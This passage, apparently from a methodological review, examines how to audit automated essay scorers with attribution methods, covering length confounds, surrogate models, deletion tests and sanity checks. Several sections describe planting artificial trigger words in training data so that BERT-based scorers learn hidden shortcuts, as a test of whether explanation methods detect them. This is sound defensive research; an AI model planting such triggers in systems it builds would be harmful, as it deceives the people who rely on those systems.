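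A masked baseline contains none of the student's words, so a rise in its score is easier to interpret. If the scorer gives a higher score to 500 mask tokens than to 100, the difference can only be due to length.

Other whole-text properties cause similar problems. Deleting or masking words never changes the order of the rest, so neither can test whether sentence order affects the score. If a scorer counts sentences by their full stops, the attributions will credit the full stops, and a teacher who sees them coloured may think the scorer is rewarding correct punctuation. If a scorer gives 0.02 points for each different word, six occurrences of "books" split that credit and get about 0.003 each, so a rich vocabulary is almost as hard to see in the attributions as length.

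### How strongly length predicts the score

Researchers have known for decades that longer essays tend to get higher scores. *Beyond Essay Length* (2004) found that the 1999 version of e-rater explained little of the variation in human scores on TOEFL essays beyond what length predicted. The 2001 version explained significantly more.

Alikaniotis and colleagues (2016) concluded that there was no strong length effect because human scores and essay length had a correlation of only 0.3 on their test set, or 0.44 by rank. These figures use the raters' scores, so they don't directly test the network. They also combine all eight ASAP prompts, which makes them nearly useless for measuring how scores depend on length.

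This happens because the prompts differ in both average essay length and scoring scale. For example, three essays on prompt 2 might have 250, 350 and 450 words and scores of 2, 3 and 4, while three on prompt 7 might have 150, 250 and 350 words and scores of 12, 16 and 20. Within each prompt, score and length are perfectly correlated. Across all six essays the correlation is −0.24, because the prompt 7 essays are shorter but are scored on a scale that goes up to 30.

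Pooling can also inflate the correlation. Essays on prompt 8 are over four times as long as answers to prompt 3, and their scores go up to 60 instead of 3. Pooling the two would produce a strong correlation even if length made no difference within either prompt. A pooled correlation of 0.3 is therefore compatible with almost any relationship within the prompts. Ranking the scores doesn't help, because the ranks still mix the scales.

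Rescaling the scores within each prompt removes part of the problem. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) found that raw ASAP scores were correlated with the essay set number and that rescaling removed this correlation. Word count still had a correlation above 0.3 with the rescaled scores. But differences in average length between prompts still distort the result. In the six-essay example, rescaling each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 raises the correlation from −0.24 to 0.85, still short of the true value of 1. It is better to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt.

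The link between length and score is often strong in studies of narrower sets of essays. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) found that human scores on two ASAP tasks correlated strongly with the numbers of words and sentences. The scores were also more closely related to the total number of simple conjunctions, such as "and", "but" and "so", than to the number of different conjunctions. The paper attributes this to students' habit of repeating these words, but it may be another effect of length, since longer essays usually contain more of them. If a word map gives "and" a positive colour, length may be the reason there too.

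Kucia and colleagues used three datasets to compare how strongly essay length correlates with human scores and with scores from Llama 3.1 70B. ELLIPSE and DREsS contain essays by English learners, with separate marks for several traits.

| Dataset | Human scores and word count | Llama scores and word count |
|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.18 | 0.33 |

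A correlation of 0.71 means that word count alone could account for half the variation in the ASAP 2.0 scores. Kucia and colleagues take the model's lower correlation as a sign that it follows the rubric's content criteria more strictly and doesn't confuse length with quality as people do.

There is a less flattering explanation. Suppose the model's scores were just the human scores with random errors added. Their correlation with length would then be

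$$r_{\text{model, length}} = r_{\text{model, human}} \times r_{\text{human, length}}$$

The model's best agreement with the raters on ASAP 2.0 was a QWK of 0.60. Its scores had about the same average and spread as the raters', so the ordinary correlation must have been about the same as the QWK. The formula gives 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.43, which is close to the observed 0.47. A less accurate grader that rewarded length exactly as much as the raters did would have produced much the same result.

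On ELLIPSE, the model's scores correlate more strongly with length than the raters' scores do. Random errors can't explain this, because they only weaken a correlation. The model gives extra weight either to length or to something else that longer essays have more of. Kucia and colleagues point out that the model's correlation with length, 0.33, is still fairly weak.

### Is length a bias or a sign of quality?

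Raters themselves may reward length. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?* analysed a large set of essays marked by highly trained raters and found that length affected the marks beyond what the writers' language proficiency could explain. The paper describes an unresolved dispute over whether length is part of writing competence or a source of bias in judging it.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) illustrates how length and score could correlate strongly without graders rewarding length. Six language models graded six sets of answers, three written by one language model and three by another. Within a question, longer answers tended to get higher scores, and each grader's median rank correlation was between 0.60 and 0.74. But one writing model's answers were about 2.3 times as long as the other's (520 characters against 230), and the average scores for the two models' answers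 were almost equal (0.868 and 0.875).

The paper's explanation is that, within a question, the longer answer usually covers more of the rubric's criteria, and that a wordier writer who covers the same criteria gains nothing. This is plausible and a good reason not to treat a within-prompt correlation as proof of bias. The comparison of averages is limited evidence, though, because it involves only two models. If the wordier model's answers were slightly worse, a small reward for length could have offset the difference in quality.

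### A scorer that only measures length

One way to put a scorer's QWK in perspective is to compare it with the QWK of a program that ignores everything except length. Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring*, did this with about 150 essays from each ASAP prompt. Their program gives the shortest essay in the batch the lowest possible score, gives the longest one the highest, and places the others in proportion:

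$$\hat{y} = y_{\min} + (y_{\max}-y_{\min})\,\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the essay's length. Marks on prompt 1 run from 2 to 12. If the shortest essay has 50 words and the longest has 800, a 350-word essay is 40 per cent of the way from the shortest to the longest and gets 6.

This formula uses no human scores, but its average QWK was 0.523. The two human raters reached 0.769 on the same essays, and the best of four small language models, which has 3 billion parameters, reached 0.388. The formula has one advantage, because it uses the shortest and longest essays in the whole batch to score each essay. The method behind the 0.388 rescales scores over the batch in a similar way. When the researchers fixed that rescaling in advance on 30 other essays per prompt, the model's result fell to 0.361.

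A fine-tuned BERT scorer reached a QWK of 0.752 in Uto's tests, well above the 0.523 for length alone, so it must use more than length. But these figures don't show how much of BERT's agreement with raters comes from length. Any report of a scorer's QWK would be more informative if it also gave the length-only figure for the same essays.

The small models did not favour long essays. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and scoring method, the model's score minus the human score fell as essays got longer. When the models gave a single overall score, this difference fell by 19 to 36 per cent of the score range between the shortest and longest quarters of the essays. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from scoring 22 per cent of the range too high to 7 per cent too low, which on prompt 1 would mean an extra 2.2 points for the shortest essays and a loss of 0.7 for the longest. Asking this model to score each trait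 separately and then rescaling the results reduced the fall from 29 to 5 percentage points.

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that these models make too little use of length, which correlates with human scores, whereas earlier work reported a bias toward long answers in large language models. The same pattern could come from a scorer that barely distinguishes good essays from bad. Suppose a scorer gives every essay on prompt 1 a 7, while raters give the shortest essays an average of 6 and the longest an average of 10. Its average error falls from +1 on the shortest essays to −3 on the longest, although it ignores length. Either way, the students who write the most lose the most compared with a human mark. An auditor looking for the cause should compare long and short essays that received the same human score.

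Jeon and Strube (2021) report in *Countering the Influence of Essay Length in Neural Essay Scoring* that leading neural scorers of the time might also be influenced by the correlation between length and score in a standard dataset. They recommend that such scorers account for a dataset's characteristics in order to focus on text quality. However, removing the influence of length may lower a scorer's QWK if the raters rewarded length.

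One practical check is to measure agreement only among essays of similar length, such as 300 to 350 words, where counting words helps little. QWK will fall somewhat in any case, because these essays also tend to have similar scores, so the length-only program should go through the same check for comparison.

### Replacing words with named features

Length is hard to see in word-level attributions because they have no entry for it. The alternative is to measure features of each essay, such as word count, number of sentences and variety of vocabulary, and divide the score among those features.

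This is simplest when the scorer takes the features as input. In *Explainable Automated Essay Scoring*, Kumar and Boulanger (2020) studied a neural network of this kind that predicted the Style mark, from 0 to 6, for stories about patience from ASAP prompt 7. Software computed 1,592 linguistic indices for each story. The researchers removed indices that hardly varied, and whenever two indices had a correlation above 0.7, they dropped the one that came later in the data file, leaving 282 inputs.

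They then used SHAP to divide each predicted mark among the inputs. The baseline was the average prediction, so an attribution describes how a story differs from the average one. The attribution for length should be near zero for a story of typical length (171 words), positive for a longer one and negative for a shorter one.

Word count could raise the predicted Style mark by up to 1.5 points or lower it by up to 1.0, which is a large effect given that the marks have a standard deviation of 1.1. The Style rubric, as the paper describes it, covers command of language, effective word choice and varied sentences, but not length. The explanation lists word count in its own row, so it shows directly that the network relies on length to predict Style.

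Kumar and Boulanger also found that an index of vocabulary variety can reflect length. The index needs at least 42 words to work and is 0 for anything shorter. The network gave stories with a 0 much lower marks, but for very short stories the index only shows that they have fewer than 42 words. The filter for correlated indices could easily miss this, since an index that drops to 0 below a threshold need not have a high overall correlation with word count.

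Other indices failed because the software analyzed poor writing incorrectly. Kumar and Boulanger suspected this in one very short and almost unintelligible story, which got a 3 from the network but a 1 from the raters. The software found no grammatical errors in it and missed its one direct object, and the supposed lack of direct objects raised the predicted score. More generally, the network raised its scores for stories with many sentence fragments and lowered them for stories with none, possibly because longer stories have room for more fragments, although the paper doesn't test this.

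Two further results are reasons for caution about the explanations. The best networks predicted the exact mark for 55 per cent of the stories, against 46 per cent for a program that always gives the most common mark. The researchers also set random quarters of the inputs to 0 and checked whether the attributions predicted the resulting change in the mark. When the attributions for the deepest network predicted a change of more than 0.1 points, such a change occurred about 73 per cent of the time, but they predicted only about 52 per cent of the changes of that size that occurred.

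### Surrogate models

Most neural scorers take in the text itself, so they have no named features to explain. An auditor can instead train a surrogate, a simpler model that learns to reproduce the scorer's outputs from named features. The auditor then explains the surrogate and hopes that the explanation also holds for the scorer.

Hemenway and Wolfe applied this approach to six scorers built on DeBERTa, one for Expression and one for Conventions on each of three prompts for grades 6 and 8. Each prompt had about 12,700 responses, and the scorers agreed with the human marks at a QWK between 0.78 and 0.89. For each response, they computed 61 features of vocabulary, sentence structure, cohesion, mechanics and task completion.

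They then trained a random forest for each scorer to predict DeBERTa's score rather than the human mark. A random forest averages the predictions of a set of decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether the response has more than four sentences. They used 100 trees per forest and trained each forest on 80 per cent of the responses.

Before interpreting the forests, Hemenway and Wolfe measured how well they reproduced DeBERTa's scores on the other 20 per cent of responses:

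$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forest's predictions}}{\text{variance of DeBERTa's scores}}$$

R² is 1 if the forest reproduces every score exactly, and 0 if it does no better than predicting DeBERTa's average score every time. The six values ranged from 0.81 to 0.95. If DeBERTa's scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the forest's typical error is 0.44 points in the worst case and 0.22 in the best.

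Simpler surrogates did much worse. A regression on six averaged groups of features, such as cohesion and grammar, had an R² between 0.33 and 0.57. It would have been easy to explain to a teacher, but it left about half of the variation in the scores unexplained.

The researchers computed SHAP values for the forests and ranked the features by their average absolute value. The top feature in all six forests was "cohesion strength". It combines the overlap of words between neighbouring sentences with the number of sentences. Another feature that was always near the top was "response completeness", which depends only on the number of sentences, n:

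$$c = \min(n/5,\ 1)$$

A one-sentence response gets 0.2, and any response with at least five sentences gets 1. A third feature, "cohesion efficiency", combines cohesion with length or development and was also often prominent. Plain word count isn't among the features that the paper names as repeatedly ranking high, but sentence count contributes to the top feature in every forest.

The names of these features can mislead. To measure overlap, the software divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of different words in the two combined. "Libraries should keep these books" and "Readers choose books" share one word out of seven, which gives 0.14. If cohesion strength multiplied average overlap by the number of sentences, ten sentences with an overlap of 0.1 would get the same value as five sentences with 0.2. The paper doesn't give the exact formula, so we can't tell from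 the rankings how much of the feature's importance is due to cohesion and how much to length.

This ambiguity affects the comparison with the rubrics. One researcher decided in advance which features corresponded to each rubric. The paper reports what share of the top 15 features' importance came from the features matched to the rubric. The share was 90 to 95 per cent for Expression but only 12 to 18 per cent for Conventions.

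Between 75 and 90 per cent of the top 20 features were the same for Expression and Conventions, so the difference between their figures doesn't show that only the Expression scorers follow their rubric. The list for Expression includes cohesion strength as evidence of organisation, while the list for Conventions covers grammar, mechanics, usage and control of complex sentences. If cohesion strength held half the importance of the top 15 features in both forests, it would add 50 percentage points to the Expression figure and nothing to the Conventions figure. If its importance came mainly from the number of sentences, a superficial feature would be raising the Expression figure.

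The forests did differ in emphasis. Vocabulary features mattered relatively more for Expression, and clause length, readability and sentence control mattered more for Conventions. Hemenway and Wolfe offer three explanations for the low Conventions figure: the scorers may really depend on general signs of quality, the list of matching features may be incomplete, or the grammar features may be too crude. The third is a serious possibility, because the grammar check covered only some patterns of subject–verb agreement, and a surrogate can't show the influence of errors that none of its features measures.

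### Association and shared credit

Even an accurate surrogate shows only which features correlate with the scores. Suppose a DeBERTa scorer scored essays only by the number of reasons they gave, and students always used one sentence per reason. A forest that had sentence count as a feature, but not the number of reasons, could reproduce every score, for an R² of 1. Its explanation would attribute the scores entirely to sentence count.

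The two models would disagree only about unusual essays. If a student added five empty sentences, the forest would predict a higher score, but DeBERTa's score would stay the same. A high R² on ordinary essays can't show whether DeBERTa relies on the number of reasons or the number of sentences, because the two increase together. Finding out requires changing one without the other.

Correlated features also make a ranking hard to interpret. If word count and sentence count rise and fall together, a surrogate can use either one, or half of each, and predict equally well. Suppose length moves the score by 0.5 points on average, and the forest splits this evenly among five closely related features. Each gets 0.1, so a vocabulary feature with 0.2 ranks above them all, although length matters more than twice as much. Hemenway and Wolfe's features are especially prone to this because many are combinations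 of others. For example, sentence count is part of response completeness, which is itself part of "evidence strength".

Kumar and Boulanger removed correlated features in advance, which concentrates the credit on the features that remain instead of spreading it across the correlated ones. Word count may then receive credit that belonged to an index they dropped, and which of the two is kept depends on the order of the columns in the data file.

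An auditor who suspects length can treat all the length-related features as a group. The group's attribution for each essay is the sum of its members' signed SHAP values, and the group's importance is the average absolute value of this sum across essays. The auditor can also train a surrogate on length measures alone. Its R² is the share of the variation in the scorer's output that can be predicted from length alone. Training a surrogate without the length measures is less informative, because the remaining features may contain enough information about length to replace them.

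Features that change together also make the effect of a revision hard to predict. One story in Kumar and Boulanger's study repeated verbs in neighbouring sentences and had a predicted Style mark of 3.47. The researchers varied the index for repeated verbs and kept the other 281 inputs constant, which suggested that removing all the repetition would raise the mark to 3.65. When they rewrote the story without the repeated verbs, the network gave it 3.98, probably because the new verbs also changed other indices.

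## Testing whether the highlighted words drive the score

An auditor can test whether the coloured words in a heat map drive an essay's score by removing them and seeing whether the score changes. Other checks show whether the map depends on the scorer at all, whether a different method would give the same map, and whether the method can find a cue that someone has deliberately trained a scorer to use. The last check takes the most work because it requires training new scorers, but it comes closest to answering whether word-level maps reveal reliance on superficial features.

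### Deletion tests

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define two measures. If x is the essay, r is the set of highlighted words and F is the score, they are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = F(x) - F(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = F(x) - F(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain. A faithful attribution map should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The original definitions use the probability of the model's predicted class, but a scorer's numerical output can replace it.

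Suppose an essay scores 4.0, and deleting the ten words with the highest attributions lowers the score to 3.1. Comprehensiveness is the size of that drop, 0.9. If deleting ten random words lowers the score to 3.8, then about 0.2 of the drop comes from losing any ten words, and only the other 0.7 is due to the ranking. One random draw may not be typical, so the auditor should repeat it perhaps 100 times and count how often the score falls to 3.1 or below.

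Sufficiency needs this comparison even more. Almost any ten-word essay gets a low score. If the ten top words score 1.6 on their own, sufficiency is 2.4, which looks like a failure. If ten random words score only 1.4, the ranking has still done slightly better than chance. (The shuffled fragments that Singla and colleagues called word-soups were in effect a sufficiency test.)

Subtracting the result of random deletion also removes most of the effect of length, because both versions of the essay lose the same number of words. An attribution map can therefore pass a deletion test even if the score depends mainly on length and the map doesn't show it.

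Applying the original measures to a numerical score adds a complication, because some words lower the score and deleting them should raise it. If the auditor ranks words by absolute attribution and deletes one worth +0.3 together with one worth −0.3, the score may not move, even though both attributions were correct. It is better to delete the most positive and the most negative words separately and check that the score moves in the expected direction each time.

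The result also depends on how many words the auditor deletes. DeYoung and colleagues average over deletions of the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, which would be 3, 15, 30, 60 and 150 words in a 300-word essay. The table shows the average fall in probability they found on each of three tasks, all with models that combine BERT with a recurrent layer.

| Ranking of tokens | Film reviews | Fact-checking | Reading comprehension |
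|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.059 | 0.077 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.212 | 0.213 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.034 | 0.029 |

On fact-checking, the fall of 0.037 for attention is little evidence of faithfulness, because random deletion produces a fall of 0.034. LIME does best on all three tasks, though part of its lead may come from its similarity to the test, since both remove words. On the film reviews, attention gave the least faithful of these maps but also the most plausible, in that it agreed best with the passages that people had marked as evidence. LIME agreed with them less well.

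### Essays that no student would write

Deleting ten words from an essay usually leaves broken sentences. "Libraries should keep these books because readers can choose for themselves" might become "Libraries should these books readers can choose for themselves". The scorer's training data contained few such sentences, so its output may reveal little about how it scores normal essays. The score may also fall because of the bad grammar rather than the loss of "keep" and "because". This is a real risk with fine-tuned transformers, given how they responded to Wang and colleagues' word swaps.

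Deleting random words also breaks sentences, but not always as badly as deleting the highlighted ones. Removing a verb does more damage than removing "the" or "very", so a method that tends to highlight verbs will beat random deletion even when the scorer doesn't rely on those verbs in particular. The auditor can reduce this problem by drawing the random words from the same parts of speech as the highlighted ones.

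Another repair is to replace each word with a placeholder, which keeps the essay's length and the positions of the other words. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, found that LIME generally located important words better when it replaced words with BERT's token for unknown words than when it used the mask token or deleted the words. They suggest that this is because fine-tuning includes unknown words but never the mask token. An auditor who controls the training could also randomly blank out words while training the scorer, so that essays with gaps resemble its training data.

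Some newer tests avoid removing whole words. Pramanik and colleagues, for example, use "soft" versions of the two measures, which disturb each token by an amount that depends on its attribution. The scorer receives a blurred version of the whole essay, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but a student still couldn't submit such an input.

A more radical fix is to retrain the model on the altered texts, so that they are no longer unusual. DeYoung and colleagues mention one such method, ROAR, which trains a new model for each fraction of the input removed. *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations* (2021) measures sufficiency similarly, by retraining a model on the highlighted text alone and comparing its accuracy with that of a model given the full text.

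Retraining makes the input familiar but changes what the test measures. Suppose a scorer relies on "censorship", and the auditor removes that word from every essay and trains a new scorer. The new scorer may learn to use "library" instead and agree with the raters just as well. The auditor could then conclude that "censorship" was unimportant, although the original scorer depended on it. Retraining shows whether the remaining words contain enough information to predict the marks. To audit a scorer already in use, the auditor has to run that same scorer on the altered essays, even though they are odd.

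### Scrambling the scorer

A map is supposed to explain a particular trained scorer, so it should change if what the scorer has learned is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into two tests for image classifiers. In the first, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, either one layer at a time or cumulatively from the output layer down, and recomputed the map. In the second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of those labels, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

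Plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same output when the weights were randomised. Its output closely resembled that of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a network.

After randomisation, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of the attributions had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. To see how this can happen, suppose a linear model gives a weight of 2 to a pixel with the value 0.9 and a weight of −1 to a pixel with the value 0.01. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives attributions of 1.8 and −0.01. If randomisation changes the weights to −1 and 3, the attributions become −0.9 and 0.03. Both signs have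 flipped, but the first pixel's attribution is still much larger in magnitude, so a map that shows only magnitude would look almost the same.

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the tests on a BERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. When they randomised the weights, the integrated-gradients maps did change, and the median similarity between old and new maps was close to zero. Their explanation is that a token's attribution is a sum over all the entries of its vector, so the effects of multiplying by the input largely cancel out, whereas each pixel in an image keeps its own multiplier. They tested only a few examples, so it would be wiser to repeat the check on the scorer under audit than to rely on their result.

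The test is easy to run when the weights are available. The auditor computes maps for perhaps 50 essays, randomises the weights, computes the maps again and correlates the two sets of signed attributions. If the same words stand out both times, the maps reflect the essays more than the scorer. A method that always gave high values to long or rare words would fail this test, and an auditor could easily conclude from its maps that the scorer rewards difficult vocabulary.

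The auditor can also shuffle the labels, by randomly reassigning the raters' marks among the essays on one prompt and training a new scorer on them. If a pattern from the original maps, such as a strong colour on "library", also appears in the new scorer's maps, it can't reflect a relationship between that word and good marks.

The test's outcome can depend on the data as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that guided backpropagation passed modified versions of the test, in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Methods may therefore fail the original test partly because its images contain only one thing to highlight. Passing is weak evidence that a map is right about the trained scorer, because a map can change completely when the weights change and still be wrong.

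### Stability across baselines, seeds and methods

Bastings and colleagues applied four attribution methods to a BERT model's classification of one sentence from a film review, and the methods disagreed about the token "eastwood". Gradient length gave it the highest value in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. A developer checking whether the model associated particular names with good or bad reviews could have found support for either answer. The example fits the low agreement between methods that Sarpong and Commey report.

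For essays, the overlap between two methods' top-ranked words is more informative than a correlation over all the words, because hundreds of words have attributions close to zero and an auditor will usually look only at the top of the ranking. Suppose two methods each pick their top ten words from a 300-word essay and have four in common. By chance they would share only 10 × 10/300, or about 0.3 words, on average, so the methods clearly agree to some extent. But six of the ten words that an auditor got from one method would be missing from the other's list.

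Two attribution maps of the same essay can disagree because of sampling noise or because they measure different things. LIME and sampled Shapley values use random masks, so their results can vary between runs, and using more masks reduces this variation. Changing the baseline or the method changes what the map measures, so two different maps can both be correct by their own definitions.

Retraining the scorer with a different random seed produces a different network. If the two networks' maps differ, the method may be unreliable, or the networks may have learned to rely on different words while agreeing equally well with the raters. A deletion test on each network can help distinguish these explanations. If removing "censorship" lowers the first network's score but not the second's, both maps may be right. The finding then applies only to the network in use, and the audit has to be repeated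 whenever the developers retrain it.

Agreement between methods is only limited evidence that they are right, because related methods can share a fault, as gradients and leave-one-out deletion do with the two linking words. To find out which method is right, we have to compare their results with what we already know the model relies on.

### Planting a cue

Bastings and colleagues created such a standard by training models to rely on an invented cue. They started with three two-label datasets: single sentences from film reviews, full film reviews of about 200 tokens, and Wikipedia comments marked as toxic or not. They then copied some of the texts, inserted an artificial word at a random position in each copy, and set the copy's label according to that word, regardless of what the text said. For example, one artificial word always meant a positive review and another a negative one. Adding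 the copies made each training set 20 per cent larger.

They used three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** one word determines the label.
- **Token in context:** the word determines the label only if a second artificial word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** two words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-word cues, they also scattered some of the artificial words through ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that a model could not predict the label from those words alone.

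Next they checked that the models had learned the cues. On test texts that all contained a cue, these models were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time. Models of the same design trained only on the original data were right 50 per cent of the time on those texts, no better than guessing, so the first models could only have got the answer from the cue. Learning the cues lowered the first models' accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

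Since the researchers knew which words mattered most, they could count how often each method ranked those words highest. Precision is the share of the top k words that were planted, where k is the number of words in the cue. The table shows precision on the full film reviews, which are closest in length to school essays.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
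| LSTM, gradient length | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| LSTM, gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, LIME, 3,000 masks | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERT, gradient times input | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
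| BERT, LIME, 3,000 masks | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All these values are far above chance, which would be about 0.005 for a single word in 200. But a method that worked for one network could do badly on another, and a method that found single-word cues could still fail on two-word cues. A precision near 0.5 on a two-word cue often means that the method found one word and missed the other. An auditor would then suspect the wrong rule, such as that the word it found affects the score on its own.

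For BERT, integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline ranked the planted word first in 59 per cent of the full reviews and 29 per cent of the single sentences. With the mask token as the baseline, the figures rose to 99 and 71 per cent. Singla and colleagues used the all-zero baseline for their BERT essay scorer, and the resulting list of top words was hard to interpret. The choice of baseline could be one reason, although their scorer is a different model with no planted cue.

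Gradient length did best for BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 on seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue, and 0.87 at worst. This is surprising because the method is crude and doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the output. But precision for BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 when the researchers averaged the gradient's entries, which lets positive and negative ones cancel, instead of taking its length. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used such averages, had found single planted words only 12 to 13 per cent of the time.

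For a BERT scorer, it therefore makes sense to compute both gradient lengths and integrated gradients with a mask baseline. The gradient lengths can suggest which words to examine, and the integrated gradients can suggest whether those words raise or lower the score. LIME needs enough masks to be useful. On the ordered pair in full reviews, its precision for BERT rose from 0.44 with 100 masks to 0.70 with 1,000, and then only to 0.71 with 3,000.

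These tests are easier for the methods than real essay scoring would be. The planted word decided the label entirely, while a superficial feature in a real scorer might add a fraction of a point. The cues were also words, which a word map can highlight, whereas a real scorer may rely on features that are not words. The models chose between two labels, each result came from a single trained model, and the study covered no large language models.

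### A planted cue in an essay scorer

The same protocol works for an essay scorer with a few changes. On ASAP 2.0, where marks run from 1 to 6, the auditor copies a random fifth of the training essays that scored 5 or less, inserts an invented word such as "blorvit" into each copy and raises its mark by one point. In another set of copies, the auditor inserts a second invented word, "drennic", and leaves the marks unchanged. The second set stops the scorer from learning that any strange word earns a point, and it provides a word that a good method should not highlight. If the scorer cuts essays off at 512 tokens, both words must come before that point.

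The auditor then trains one scorer on the enlarged set and another on the original essays. Before looking at any maps, the auditor adds the invented words to essays that neither scorer has seen. "Blorvit" should raise the first scorer's marks by about a point and "drennic" should barely change them, while the second scorer should respond equally to both words. Both scorers should also have about the same QWK on unaltered essays. Unless these checks succeed, there is no known answer to compare the maps with.

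For each method, the auditor can record how often "blorvit" ranks first, how close its attribution is to one point, and how often "drennic" gets a strong colour. Repeating the experiment with bonuses of 0.5 and 0.25 points would show how small a cue each method can detect. If a method reliably finds the word at 0.5 points but misses it at 0.25, and its maps of the real scorer show no suspicious word, the auditor has some grounds to rule out a single-word cue worth half a point or more, but not a smaller one.

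The cue can also be a property of the whole essay, such as its sentence count. The auditor could add a point to the score of every training essay with more than 25 sentences and see what the maps look like. If the credit falls on full stops, or spreads thinly over all the words, the auditor can look for the same pattern in the real scorer's maps. If the maps show nothing unusual, word-level maps from this method can't reveal reliance on sentence count.

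Singla and colleagues' word-insertion experiment differed because the scorers were already trained and there was no known rule to check the maps against.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspects

Bastings and colleagues knew which word to look for, but an auditor often doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation with images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added one of three cues to the training images for a particular class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. In one task, models estimated age from X-rays of children's hands, and the tag appeared on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. They classed a model as relying on the cue if adding it moved more than 85 per cent of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10 per cent.

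The researchers measured the similarity of maps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the hand X-rays with a tag, they compared the maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The similarity was 0.65 to 0.81 for the model that relied on the tag, so an auditor who already suspected the tag would have found some confirmation. But it was still 0.46 to 0.61 for the normal model, which ignored the tag. The methods tended to highlight the tag whether or not the model used it. None of them worked reliably for the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

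This false alarm is a concern for essay maps too, because a misspelling or an unusual word stands out in an essay much as a tag does in an X-ray. The experiment above uses the invented word "drennic" to test for this problem.

The study also compared the two models on X-rays without a tag, since an auditor who doesn't know about the cue may never examine an image that contains it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps gave no clear warning, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the two models' maps had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39. However, two normal models might differ just as much, and an auditor rarely has a clean model for comparison. Even if the difference were real, an auditor couldn't tell from it what the cue was.

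Better evidence comes from their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions, usually with an explanation, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some had been warned about possible cues. The table shows the median ratings for attribution maps, for TCAV, which measures reliance on a concept the user names, and for predictions alone.

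| | Normal model, no warning | Cue model, no warning | Normal model, warned | Cue model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw attribution maps were a little more doubtful about the defective model, but their median rating was still in the middle of the scale. A warning changed neither of their median ratings. Only participants who were warned and used TCAV tended to reject the defective model. TCAV requires the user to name the cue first, so it can't find one that nobody has thought of.

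*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on unknown cues and concludes that some may be effective. Neither study settles what happens with text, where an auditor can read every highlighted word. However, Bastings and colleagues doubt that people could spot even a simple rule about grammar and position from a dozen highlights.

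An audit team could run a version of the experiment on itself. One member trains several essay scorers, plants a cue in some of them and keeps the details secret. The others study the maps and report which scorers they distrust and why. If they miss the planted cues, or flag the clean scorers just as often, then finding nothing in the real scorer is little evidence that it doesn't rely on such cues.

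### Benchmarks for language models

Tests on language models often use text in which the relevant part is supposed to be obvious. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages by joining a story extract to a science text and adding a question that only the science text answers. In one example, a sentence about a woman returning to her village after a storm is followed by one about photosynthesis occurring mainly in leaves, and the question is where photosynthesis takes place. The benchmark score is the attribution to the relevant words of the science text minus the attribution to the story.

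Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on the four language models tested, and the researchers' own method, HETA, scored between 4.25 and 5.10. These figures can't match the score's definition. The attributions are normalised to add up to 1, so a method that gave all the credit to the right words would score 1. The published results may still rank the methods correctly, but the size of the differences is hard to interpret.

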